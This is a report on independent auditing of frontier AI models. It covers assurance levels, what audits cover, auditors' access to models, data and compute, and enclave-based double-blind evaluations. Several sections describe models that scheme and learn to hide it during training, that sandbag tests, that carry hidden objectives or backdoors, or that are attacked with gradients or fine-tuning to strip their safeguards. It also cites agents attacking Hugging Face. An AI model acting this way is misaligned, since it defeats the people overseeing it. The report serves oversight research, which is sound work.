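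AAL-2 auditors check for themselves that the deployed model is the one they audited, for example by comparing the two models' statistical signatures. They rerun a sample of the company's own tests, check whether the model deliberately underperforms, and compare release checklists with what staff say happened. They can then state that the company followed its release procedure for a particular deployment. They could still miss a system or training run that the company hid from them.

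At AAL-3, everything the company does is in scope unless there is a reason to exclude it, and auditors review major decisions as the company makes them. They also use compute accounting, which tracks how the company uses its computing power, to rule out undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. But Brundage and colleagues accept that someone who expects the company to cheat at every opportunity would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

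AAL-4, the level meant for sceptics, borrows from arms control and could one day help the United States and China check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. Inspectors would take apart sample chips to look for tampering, whistleblowers could earn rewards for reporting hidden computing power, and specialist teams would attack the verification system itself.

### Who needs which level

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI, and want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. They suggest that the leaders could include, for example, any company that in the past year had produced a system within three months of the best at the time. AAL-1 is a sensible baseline because it matches the best existing practice, so companies can adopt it now. Brundage and colleagues count an earlier METR review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples.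 The leading companies are likely to create new risks first, which justifies examining their practices more closely and relying less on their statements.

Cost also affects the choice. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. These costs are unlikely to stop the largest developers. Skilled auditors and secure ways to share secrets are scarcer than money. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year if companies invested in protecting their intellectual property and auditors standardised their methods.

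AAL-1 is probably too low for a disputed deployment decision, because auditors at that level cannot detect a gap between a company's documents and its practice. If they had audited the release of Mythos Preview, they could have tested the model's hacking ability, as the UK's AI Security Institute did, but would have taken Anthropic's account of its internal review largely on trust.

### What the upper levels still lack

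In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 to be at least very difficult and AAL-4 to be infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

The hardest problem is establishing that nobody has left out anything important. Auditors must know this to rule out deception, but some of the most serious acts leave few traces. An employee could disable a safety feature with a small change, or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Compute accounting would limit the size of any hidden training run, because auditors would be able to explain nearly all of a company's computing. But auditors cannot yet do this reliably for a whole company, and compute accounting would not reveal that someone had copied the weights to a USB stick.

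Auditors would also need to know when a finding stops being true. One low-tech option is to place auditors inside the company, as American regulators do at nuclear plants and the largest financial institutions. Another option is a data diode, a device that lets agreed information out of a data centre but no commands in.

Secrecy complicates both answers, since the information that would convince an outsider is often what the company most needs to protect. A zero-knowledge proof could help, because it lets a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data. Such proofs still take too much computation for practical use on frontier models.

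### The Frontier Model Forum's narrower account

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, proposes a more modest role for outsiders. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessments as complementing a company's internal work "where appropriate", not replacing it. The Forum explicitly leaves out broader auditing and checks of regulatory compliance.

The Forum describes three functions for outside assessors. They can confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or reviewing its methods and reasoning. They can test the same safety claims with methods of their own choosing. Or they can supply expertise the developer lacks, such as knowledge of biological weapons. The developer decides when to involve them and how deeply, based partly on how close the model is to a dangerous threshold. For a model far from any threshold, the Forum thinks targeted confirmation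 may be enough. But the developer uses its own tests to judge that distance, so if they underestimate the model's capabilities, the developer will also order too light a check.

The Forum is cautious partly because few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and without technical standards their results are hard to compare. Repeating a full set of tests also takes a lot of time and computing power, and may expose company secrets. The Forum therefore wants assessors to receive only the information they need. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes a case in which the company asked outsiders to review its methods instead of running their own tests, because few groups outside the major laboratories had the infrastructure and expertise to run the large worst-case experiments involved.

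These are good reasons to limit some technical tests, but not to keep outsiders from examining governance. Reading approval records and interviewing the people who signed them do not require a large computing cluster. In the Forum's account, the closest thing to an audit is a "holistic review", which traces the reasoning from test results to the deployment decision. The Forum notes that the reviewer learns how the safeguards are meant to work but gets limited evidence of how they perform in practice.

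### Assessing the training run

Even full access to a finished model may not show an auditor how it became dangerous. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders also examine post-training, when a developer uses examples and rewards to shape the model's behaviour. Apollo, which studies scheming, argues that a scheming model can pass final tests if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and its reasoning is hard to interpret. Checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved earlier in training, may not yet have both traits, so scheming may be easier to detect in them.

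A longer version, *We need 3rd party training run assessments*, posted on LessWrong by Apollo Research's head of research, Alex Meinke, explains how the evidence could fade. Suppose a model with an unwanted goal discovers that it earns more reward by pretending to share its developer's aims. At first it probably has to work through this strategy in its written reasoning. With practice the strategy becomes automatic, and penalties for long answers discourage the model from spelling it out. Training in a helpful and harmless style makes the wording milder. The developer may also notice alarming passages and train the model on nicer-looking ones. Each time the model is caught misbehaving, it learns to be more careful. Meinke estimates a chance of roughly 50% or more that scheming would be detectable during training and much harder to detect afterwards.

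Apollo proposes three tiers of access:

- **Checkpoint evaluations:** Outsiders test intermediate versions without seeing the training data. They can send tests for the developer to run, which Apollo thinks could start right away, or question the checkpoints directly and follow up on what they find.
- **Data inspections:** Outsiders examine the training examples, tasks, reward signals and the model's own attempts. This can show whether the developer's training actually rewarded scheming, which an artificial test cannot. A pilot could cover only the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently, or use an old training run whose secrets have lost much of their value.
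- **Process reviews:** The developer shares a log of the problems its staff noticed and what they did about each one. Every fix may be reasonable, but many fixes together can teach a model to stop showing signs of trouble.

Apollo argues that testing a finished model delays its release, whereas outsiders can study a training run while it is under way. Studying the run would avoid that delay, but the developer's staff would still have to prepare data and answer questions, and Apollo describes the teams that work on a model's alignment as already rushed.

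Apollo concedes several objections. The evaluators would see some of the industry's most valuable secrets, and they couldn't be made to forget a new training method, which may take only a sentence to describe. Nobody has yet seen this kind of scheming emerge in practice, so it is unclear exactly how to test for it. Outsiders need access to develop good methods, but developers have little reason to grant it until those methods exist. Developers also gain little from the work, because they are better placed than outsiders to find the faults that affect their products.

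A model might also begin scheming after training, by reasoning its way to it during use. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, Alex Mallen commented on Meinke's post that he found this somewhat more plausible than scheming that emerges during training. If Mallen is right, an outsider could inspect the whole training run and find no sign of scheming. Meinke doubts that a model could work out both a stable goal and the limits of its oversight through reasoning alone.

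The evidence so far supports only part of the proposal. MINT Research describes a test that Apollo ran on checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late checkpoint sided with the automated grader against the developer's wishes 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one. Checkpoint tests can therefore track a change in behaviour. But here the unwanted tendency became easier to see during training, while Apollo's main argument is that it would become harder to see.

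Deliberately planted behaviour may be a better reason to inspect training data. If someone trained a model to sabotage a rival's software whenever a secret phrase appeared, testers of the finished model would have to guess the phrase, but it would probably appear in the data. A company that had planted the phrase would not willingly hand over that data, so auditors would need a way to detect omissions. Brundage and colleagues do not expect auditors to have one below AAL-3.

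### Signs of a bad scope

A reader can often spot a bad scope by checking whether it excludes the question the decision depended on. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covered the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, but its agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training. Without knowing this, outsiders cannot judge whether the next model is likely to do the same.

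A narrow scope can still be useful. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation, including the role of training, could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. METR also listed what it excluded, so readers know which questions remain open, but this approach works only if someone eventually investigates them.

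Another warning sign is a conclusion that covers more than the auditor examined. If Northgate's auditor examined only the public service, the report cannot support the claim that Tern 2 is safe to deploy, because internal use by Northgate's staff also counts as deployment. Readers should also be suspicious if the developer chose the dates or model versions after seeing test results, or if the auditor found a problem just outside the agreed scope and could not pursue it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to change the scope as they learn more. They also want every audit report to list what it excluded and why, so that readers can tell whether the auditor ran out of time or was refused access.

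### Whether the word "audit" is premature

Some critics think the field is too immature for any of this to count as auditing. Krywko wrote in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that no standard existed for a rigorous audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise to match every role in the development team. The small team that Brundage and colleagues envisage for AAL-1 would have far less expertise than that.

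Brundage and colleagues concede that frontier AI has no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed audit criteria, and that AAL-1 would not qualify as an audit under the standards of some other fields. Even in finance, where standards are mature, the public tends to believe that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors promise much less. An AI company could exploit the same misunderstanding by advertising a few weeks of testing as an audit.

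Many useful findings do not depend on an industry standard. An auditor can establish whether customers received the version that the company tested, or whether the release committee approved the release before the test results came in. The company's own safety framework can serve as the standard if it is clear enough. OpenAI's framework was not clear enough in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, so an auditor would first have had to settle what its rule required.

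The critics' case is strongest when an auditor declares a model acceptably safe, because no accepted standard defines how much risk is acceptable. Auditors can give an opinion, but they should state whose criteria they used. Until better standards exist, it would be more accurate to call AAL-1 work a "limited review" and reserve "audit" for engagements in which the auditor has checked the company's records directly.

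## How much access, data and compute an auditor needs

When METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved in the attack. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from their report.

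Once an auditor and a developer agree on a scope, they still have to decide what the auditor can see, how many tests the auditor can run, and how much computing power (compute) the auditor can use. Developers often resist giving access to a model's internals, so it matters whether an auditor can make up for missing access with more data or compute.

### Why outputs alone may not be enough

Black-box access is the easiest kind to grant. Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that it is the minimum for an informative audit. It gives evidence about the system itself, works on any type of model and exposes fewer secrets than deeper access does.

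*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need to do more than send a model inputs and read its outputs. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone could test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. They can easily miss a failure that only an odd string of characters sets off. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. And an auditor who sees only the finished product can't tell whether the model itself refused a request or a filter blocked it.

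Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. With access only to outputs, they can compare the answers it gives to users who say they are liberal or conservative, but they may miss pandering that their questions don't bring out. With white-box access, they can also check whether the model's internal computations differ according to the user's politics. Finding no difference would be stronger evidence that the model does not pander. Casper and colleagues concede that methods for interpreting a model's internals are still imperfect. But they worry that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it may persuade the public to trust a system that nobody has examined properly.

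### What each kind of access lets an auditor find

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides an auditor's access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time.

An ordinary customer account is poorly suited to an audit because safeguards hide what the model can do and usage limits may prevent enough tests for a reliable result. An auditor can learn much more from a version without safety training or filters. Checkpoints from earlier in training show how the model's behaviour developed. Reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working through a problem, can help show whether it failed a task because it couldn't do it or because it refused or held back.

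A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token. An auditor with access to these probabilities can calculate the chance of a particular reply directly, while one who sees only the replies has to sample many of them to estimate how often something happens. Access to the probabilities reduces the sampling less if the model could express the same harmful content in thousands of ways.

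**Activations, gradients and weights.** Activations are the numbers a model computes, layer by layer, as it processes text. They can contain information that does not appear in the reply. An auditor can train a probe, a small program that uses these numbers to predict, for example, whether the reply is a lie. Gradients measure how a small change in the input would change the output, so an auditor can use them to search systematically for inputs that defeat a safeguard. Casper and colleagues note that people found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients to attack open models and then trying the same inputs on the closed ones. These methods need the weights to be loaded on a machine, but it can be the developer's, so the auditor does not need a copy.

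**Fine-tuning** means training the model further on examples the auditor chooses. Safety training often teaches a model to withhold a dangerous ability without removing it, and researchers have undone nearly all of a model's safety training with a small number of harmful examples. Fine-tuning can therefore reveal abilities that ordinary prompts don't. This test matters most if customers will be able to fine-tune the model, or if someone might steal the weights.

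**Data, documents, logs and staff.** Casper and colleagues call access to these "outside-the-box" access. Training data can show which hazardous topics the model was trained on and whether the test questions were included. Researchers who inspected widely used public datasets found child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Documents such as the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, can explain why a model declined a task. Code and training settings save auditors time, since a developer may have spent months finding settings that work. Logs can reveal test runs that a summary left out, and staff can explain choices that nobody wrote down. Developers sometimes disclose far less. In one evaluation by METR, OpenAI simply attested that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

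Researchers label these kinds of access inconsistently. Charnock and colleagues count reasoning traces as black-box access and ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box, a middle category that gives a partial view of the internals. Brundage and colleagues count reasoning traces as grey-box and custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box, while Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor could do, because readers can learn very little from a label like "grey-box access" alone.

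### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three Access Levels (ALs), each of which includes everything in the one before it. The ALs grade only access, whereas the AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues grade a whole audit.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Outputs from several versions, including one without safety training; reasoning traces; filters on or off | System prompt and tools; hazardous topics in the training data; how the safeguards work and perform; the developer's assertions about its own tests | At least 20 working days |
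| AL2 | Probabilities, sampling settings, fine-tuning, the filters' responses | Detailed tool settings and test methods | At least 20 working days |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards goals the auditor defines, direct access to the filters | Breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts; the filters' thresholds | More than 20 working days |

The European Union's code of practice asks for "appropriate" access but does not define the term precisely. Charnock and colleagues read AL1 as the minimum the code requires, but acknowledge that other readings are possible. They think AL1 might suit a minor update and AL2 a significant jump in capability. They suggest AL3 when a model is much more capable than its predecessors and the decision to deploy it depends on the test results. In January 2026 they judged that developers could clearly provide AL2,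 but they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

The outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had only about a week. That is enough time to run existing tests, but rarely enough to design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. A longer audit may delay the release, and the developer may change the model in the meantime.

### The developers' case against deep access

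Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving auditors access. Outsiders can use a model's probabilities to work out details of its size and design, and with activations and gradients they might reconstruct some of its weights. A malicious auditor could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Even if the auditor was honest, a leaked list of a filter's weaknesses would help attackers. Auditors who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Precautions against these risks also take up staff time.

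Some in the industry have also argued that deep access is unnecessary. Casper and colleagues report that Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance, such as testing inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. They call that claim unsubstantiated.

Charnock and colleagues think that developers can manage most of the risks with temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and interfaces that keep the weights on the company's servers. Secure enclaves may eventually help too. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. This argument holds for know-how, but auditors would still add to the number of people who could leak a secret. Black-box access is also risky, since outsiders have used ordinary interfaces to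 extract training data and to train rival models on the replies.

Developers also have less respectable reasons to refuse deep access. It could expose poor performance or careless risk management, which might damage the company's reputation or create legal liability. When a company cites trade secrets, outsiders usually can't tell whether that is the real reason.

### The hidden-objective game

Researchers can test how much access matters by planting a flaw in a model and seeing which auditors find it. Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a game in which teams of auditors investigated a language model with a hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, while the team limited to ordinary queries did not.

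The game supports the argument for deeper access, but the comparison does not show whether the weights or the training data made the difference. This matters because a developer might be willing to share only one of them.

Later work has made the advantage of white-box access look less certain. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country. They then trained all the models not to confess. An AI agent, instead of the human teams, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

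With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. Its best tool, which was black-box, raised the rate to 58.0%. The tool used a second AI model to write many different openings, which the target model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. When the agent had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat. The improvement therefore came mostly from sending more varied prompts, which uses compute but doesn't require access to the target model's internals.

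White-box tools helped with only some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the milder training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. One tool, which altered the model's activations to make it more honest, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%.

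These results don't contradict the earlier game, because the agent had no access to the training data. The agent was also a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often ignored or misread useful evidence from its tools. A more skilled investigator might have learned more from the model's internals, but white-box access is of little use to an auditor without the expertise to use it. In a related game about deliberate underperformance, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning helped auditors more than any other method, but that they still could not reliably identify the underperforming models.

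### Measuring what one resource is worth in another

Goyal and colleagues varied access, data and compute together. For three audit tasks, they trained probes on the information an auditor would see, then measured how well each probe did on new cases. They measured data as the number of queries or transcripts available to the auditor, and compute as the size of the probe. They ran every combination 64 times to allow for chance.

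An auditor can accept any of several combinations of access, data and compute if they produce equally accurate audits. For example, an auditor who cannot see a model's internals might be as accurate as one who can by using ten times as many transcripts. The experiments show that the amount of one resource needed to replace another varies greatly from task to task, and that for some tasks no amount is enough.

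**Fairness.** The first task used 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort inputs into two categories. The probe had to estimate how much more often a classifier gave a positive prediction to one group than to another. Data mattered most. With a reasonably large probe, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, whereas access to the internals cut it by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the classifier's outputs, and an auditor needs enough outputs to estimate them. A larger probe also helped, especially with plenty of data.

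**Manipulation.** In the second task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. For example, a lender might submit a rejected applicant's details but report the answer for someone the model would approve. The probe had to detect which responses from 1,500 small classifiers had been swapped.

The researchers scored this task by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). A detector gives each response a suspicion score, and AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen dishonest response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing.

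Probes given only the predictions scored about 0.50, however much data or compute they had. A "yes" or "no" doesn't show which input produced it. Access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, the layer nearest the output another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input another 0.05. More data helped only if the probe had access to more than the prediction, and only up to about 100 queries per classifier.

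The simulated developer cheated carefully, choosing substitute inputs with similar raw scores. When the researchers tried a cruder method of substitution, the raw score alone was enough to detect it almost perfectly. A more determined developer could also fake the activations, which would be harder but would take a more sophisticated check to catch. The result qualifies Cen and Alur's claim that black-box tests are guaranteed to reflect how a system behaves in practice. The claim holds only if the auditor knows that the replies came from the model in response to the auditor's queries.

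**Lies.** In the third task, four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters judged whether simple statements were true or false. Some had instructions to deceive the user. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instructions. The table gives the largest probe's AUROC, averaged over the four models.

| What the auditor sees | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
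|---|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Reply text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

An auditor with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 scored by an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's internals. With both the layer and the larger set of transcripts, the score rose to 0.98. The deeper layers added little, so a developer could withhold them with almost no effect on this particular audit. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger raised the average score by at most 0.035. Probe size mattered more with only 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, where it changed the score by 0.07 to 0.10, depending on the model.

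The averages hide large differences between models. For Mistral's model, 1,000 transcripts with word probabilities scored 0.86, about the same as 100 transcripts with the first hidden layer (0.85). For Qwen, even 3,000 transcripts with word probabilities scored only 0.88, compared with 0.98 for 100 transcripts with the first hidden layer. An auditor who relied on the Mistral result would have overestimated how well extra transcripts could make up for not having Qwen's first hidden layer.

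Charnock and colleagues had argued that one form of access does not appear to substitute for another. Their example was a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour), which is very hard to find by examining outputs, even with the full training dataset and documentation. The manipulation task supports their view, but the fairness task doesn't. A general rule about access is therefore likely to be wrong for some claims, so auditors should decide what access they need for each claim.

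### Unfamiliar lies and other limits

The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With the most data and full access, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one test, a user stated a harmful purpose and the model deliberately chose the wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. The probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47 on this test, no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts of the original kind of lie made probes with access to hidden layers slightly worse, on average, at detecting new kinds. The probes may have learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, which would not help when a model lies for another reason.

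A detector with a high AUROC can still give mostly false warnings when lies are rare. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is a lie, and a detector catches 90% of lies but also flags 5% of honest replies. Among 100,000 replies, it would flag 90 lies and 4,995 honest replies, so fewer than 2% of its warnings would be correct.

The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny, with five input numbers and three small hidden layers, so we can learn little from them about the internals of a frontier model. The language models were real, but the researchers already knew which replies were lies. An auditor of a new model would first have to collect examples and work out which were lies, which may be the hardest part. The study also did not vary access to training data, documents or logs, or the length of the audit. Its scores are a lower limit on what an auditor can achieve with each combination of resources,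 because a better method might get more from the same resources.

These experiments also covered compute only in a narrow sense. A larger probe usually did little to improve lie detection, but we can't infer from this how much compute is needed to test a dangerous capability. For example, Claude Mythos Preview's success at simulated cyberattacks depended on its token budget.

### Bargaining over one claim

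An auditor might apply this evidence to Northgate's claim that Tern 2 completes fewer than 30 of the 40 simulated intrusions. With its safeguards off, Tern 2 completed 22. Eight more would have barred its release, so the claim holds only if at least 11 of the 18 failures show a real lack of ability. Tern 2 may have failed some of them because its budget was too small, or because it recognised the test and held back.

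The auditor begins by asking for almost everything, and Northgate offers much less.

| Resource | Auditor's request | Northgate's offer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| View of the model | Activations and a copy of the weights | Outputs with safeguards off | Outputs with safeguards off, reasoning traces and probabilities |
| Fine-tuning | Unrestricted | None | Northgate trains copies on the auditor's examples, lets the auditor test them, then deletes them |
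| Logs | Every attempt at all 40 tasks | The final attempt at each task | Every attempt, which the auditor reads on Northgate's premises |
| Compute | 300 million tokens for each of the 40 tasks | 100 million tokens for each | 300 million tokens for each of the 18 failed tasks |
| Time | 30 working days | 10 working days | 25 working days |

The auditor can do without the activations. The most obvious use for them here would be detecting whether Tern 2 was lying when it reported that it was stuck. The closest case in the experiments by Goyal and colleagues is a model that denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. Even with full access, probes trained on ordinary lies scored 0.56 on such denials for Llama, 0.68 for Mistral and 0.87 for Qwen. Probes this unreliable could not settle whether 11 particular failures were genuine.

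The auditor can also save compute by using the larger budget only for the 18 tasks Tern 2 failed, since its 22 successes already count against it. With one attempt per task, this reduces the total from 12 billion tokens to 5.4 billion.

Fine-tuning is worth insisting on, because more ordinary prompts may never reveal the full ability of a model that is holding back. If Tern 2 starts completing an intrusion after training on a few examples of similar tasks, it probably had most of the ability already, though the examples may also have taught it something new. Northgate would run the training itself, so the auditor should include a harmless marker in the examples, such as ending every answer with a particular word. If the trained copy does the same, Northgate used at least some of the auditor's examples.

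If Tern 2 now completes 30 or more tasks without having learned the skill from the examples, the claim is false. If it completes 26, the auditor can report that the claim held under a larger budget and fine-tuning, and should add that nobody outside Northgate examined the activations. If Northgate had refused fine-tuning, the auditor could still have tested whether a larger budget changed the score, but would have had to state in the report that they could not rule out deliberate underperformance.

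## Testing without exposing model weights or test questions

The agreement over Tern 2 protects Northgate's weights but not the auditor's questions. Northgate's staff see every example the auditor supplies for fine-tuning, and its servers receive every test question as readable text. If those questions get into the training data for Tern 3, that model will do well on the test whether or not it is safer.

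*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes a conflict in which each side needs something the other has good reason to hide. Evaluators have another reason to keep their questions secret, since questions about weapons or cyberattacks can themselves be dangerous. The scoring method may need to stay secret too. Volkswagen cheated on the US emissions test with software that recognised the test from clues such as speed and steering-wheel position, and weakened the emission controls the rest of the time. An AI developer wouldn't need such software to cheat, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout.

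Questions can also leak by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training data of roughly half of 31 models. A developer can promise not to keep an evaluator's prompts, but the evaluator cannot verify this. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private set. Evaluators could avoid the problem by running the model on their own computers, but Trask and colleagues know of no developer that has given an evaluator a frontier model's weights to protect a test.

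Keeping tests secret from the developer can also limit what auditors find. After METR, then called ARC, audited one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues would rather have developers tell evaluators more about the model, even if evaluators then waste some time rediscovering what the developer already knows. An evaluator can often describe a test's tools and format without revealing the questions.

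### What each arrangement protects

| Arrangement | Does it protect the weights? | Does it protect the questions? | Whom the parties must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's interface, with a promise not to keep prompts | Largely | Only if the developer keeps its promise | The developer |
| Controlled work on the developer's premises | Yes, if the developer controls what leaves the building | No, if the model runs on machines the developer can monitor | The visiting evaluators and the developer |
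| Evaluator's code, run by the developer | Yes | No, because the developer reads the code before approving it | The developer, to run the code on the right model |
| Neutral intermediary that sees everything | Yes, from the evaluator | Yes, from the developer | The intermediary |
| Secure enclave | Yes | Yes | The chip maker, the software inside, and whoever checks the hardware's certificate |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | Not in the audit schemes that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed | The cryptography and the software that implements it |

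On-site auditing is best suited to evidence that already belongs to the developer, such as logs and approval records, because reading it reveals little of the auditor's own confidential information. Working on site also reduces some risks to the developer. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) warns that remote evaluations are vulnerable to model theft and other cyberattacks. But if the auditor brings a private test, it still passes through the developer's machines, which could expose the questions.

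A neutral intermediary could keep both the model weights and the test questions confidential without new technology. But it would be hard to find one that both sides trust, and developers would have to give up some control over the evaluation.

A zero-knowledge proof could show that a model with a particular hash produced a particular answer, but *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) estimates that generating the proof takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as running the model. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, researchers have reduced this overhead over the past two years, and real-time proofs for frontier models are becoming plausible within the next few years. The proof would show only that the computation was correct. It would not stop Northgate from reading the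 auditor's questions if Northgate's computers had to process them.

### How hardware attestation works

A secure enclave encrypts everything it holds in memory so that the machine's owner cannot read it. But a program inside the enclave could copy the test questions and send them out, so the evaluator also needs to know which program will receive them.

The hardware deals with this through attestation, a signed statement of what software is running. It works as follows:

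1. The manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to create a signing key, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate that lets anyone check the chip's signatures.
2. As the enclave starts, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before running it, from the firmware up to the application.
3. The chip signs the resulting hashes. The signed statement includes a random number that the evaluator has just supplied, so the operator can't pass off an old statement as new. It also includes a fresh encryption key that belongs to this particular enclave.
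4. The evaluator compares the hashes with those of software they have examined. If everything matches, they encrypt their questions with the enclave's key and send them.

The comparison is useful only if the evaluator knows what software each hash stands for. Ideally, anyone can rebuild the software from its public source code and get the same hash. Without such "reproducible builds", the hash proves that the enclave is running one fixed program but not what the program does.

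A cloud company would normally need the chip maker's help to defeat a well-built enclave, which makes the enclave a much stronger protection than a promise. But the lowest layers of software are closed-source, so everyone has to trust the chip maker for those. According to FAR.AI's report, current enclaves also offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, which matters if the machine is in the data centre of the company being audited.

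A double-blind evaluation is harder still, because each party has secrets to protect from the other. Trask and colleagues begin with a puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their fortunes. Both could inspect a short program that compares two numbers, confirm through attestation that an enclave is running it, and then enter their figures. But a developer may regard the code that runs its model as a trade secret, and an evaluator may want to hide its scoring method. In that case, neither can inspect the whole program, so neither can safely approve it.

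Their solution lets each side black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list. These operations might add or multiply arrays of numbers, but could not open a network connection. A program checks the hidden code against the list, so the evaluator knows the code cannot send the questions anywhere, even without knowing how the model works.

### The Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite pilot

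On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced that outsiders had tested one of its closed models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in this way. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as the first such test of a proprietary, frontier-class model. In one evaluation, AVERI used questions from AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry group MLCommons. In the other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content in Singapore's context. The non-profit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that manages the exchange.

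AVERI's questions came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed. They covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The procedure that Trask and colleagues set out has seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator gathers the questions and any code for scoring.
2. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
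3. Each party requests an attestation and checks which software is running.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, the parties exchange mock versions of the model or the test. An evaluator can then write and debug code without seeing the real model.
5. Each party uploads its confidential material and code, with any secret parts blacked out.
6. Each party reviews the other's code and approves it. The enclave will not run code that only one of them has approved.
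7. The enclave runs the evaluation and releases the result to whichever party the two had agreed should receive it.

AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and graded them. According to MINT Research, AVERI then gave Google a confidential report, and the partners published their method but no safety score.

The evaluation ran on a Google Cloud virtual machine. Intel's TDX technology encrypted the main memory, and a single 80-gigabyte Nvidia H100 chip ran the model. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5%, citing Nvidia's 2023 tests of the chip. Legal agreements, code review and coordination took more effort than the computing did.

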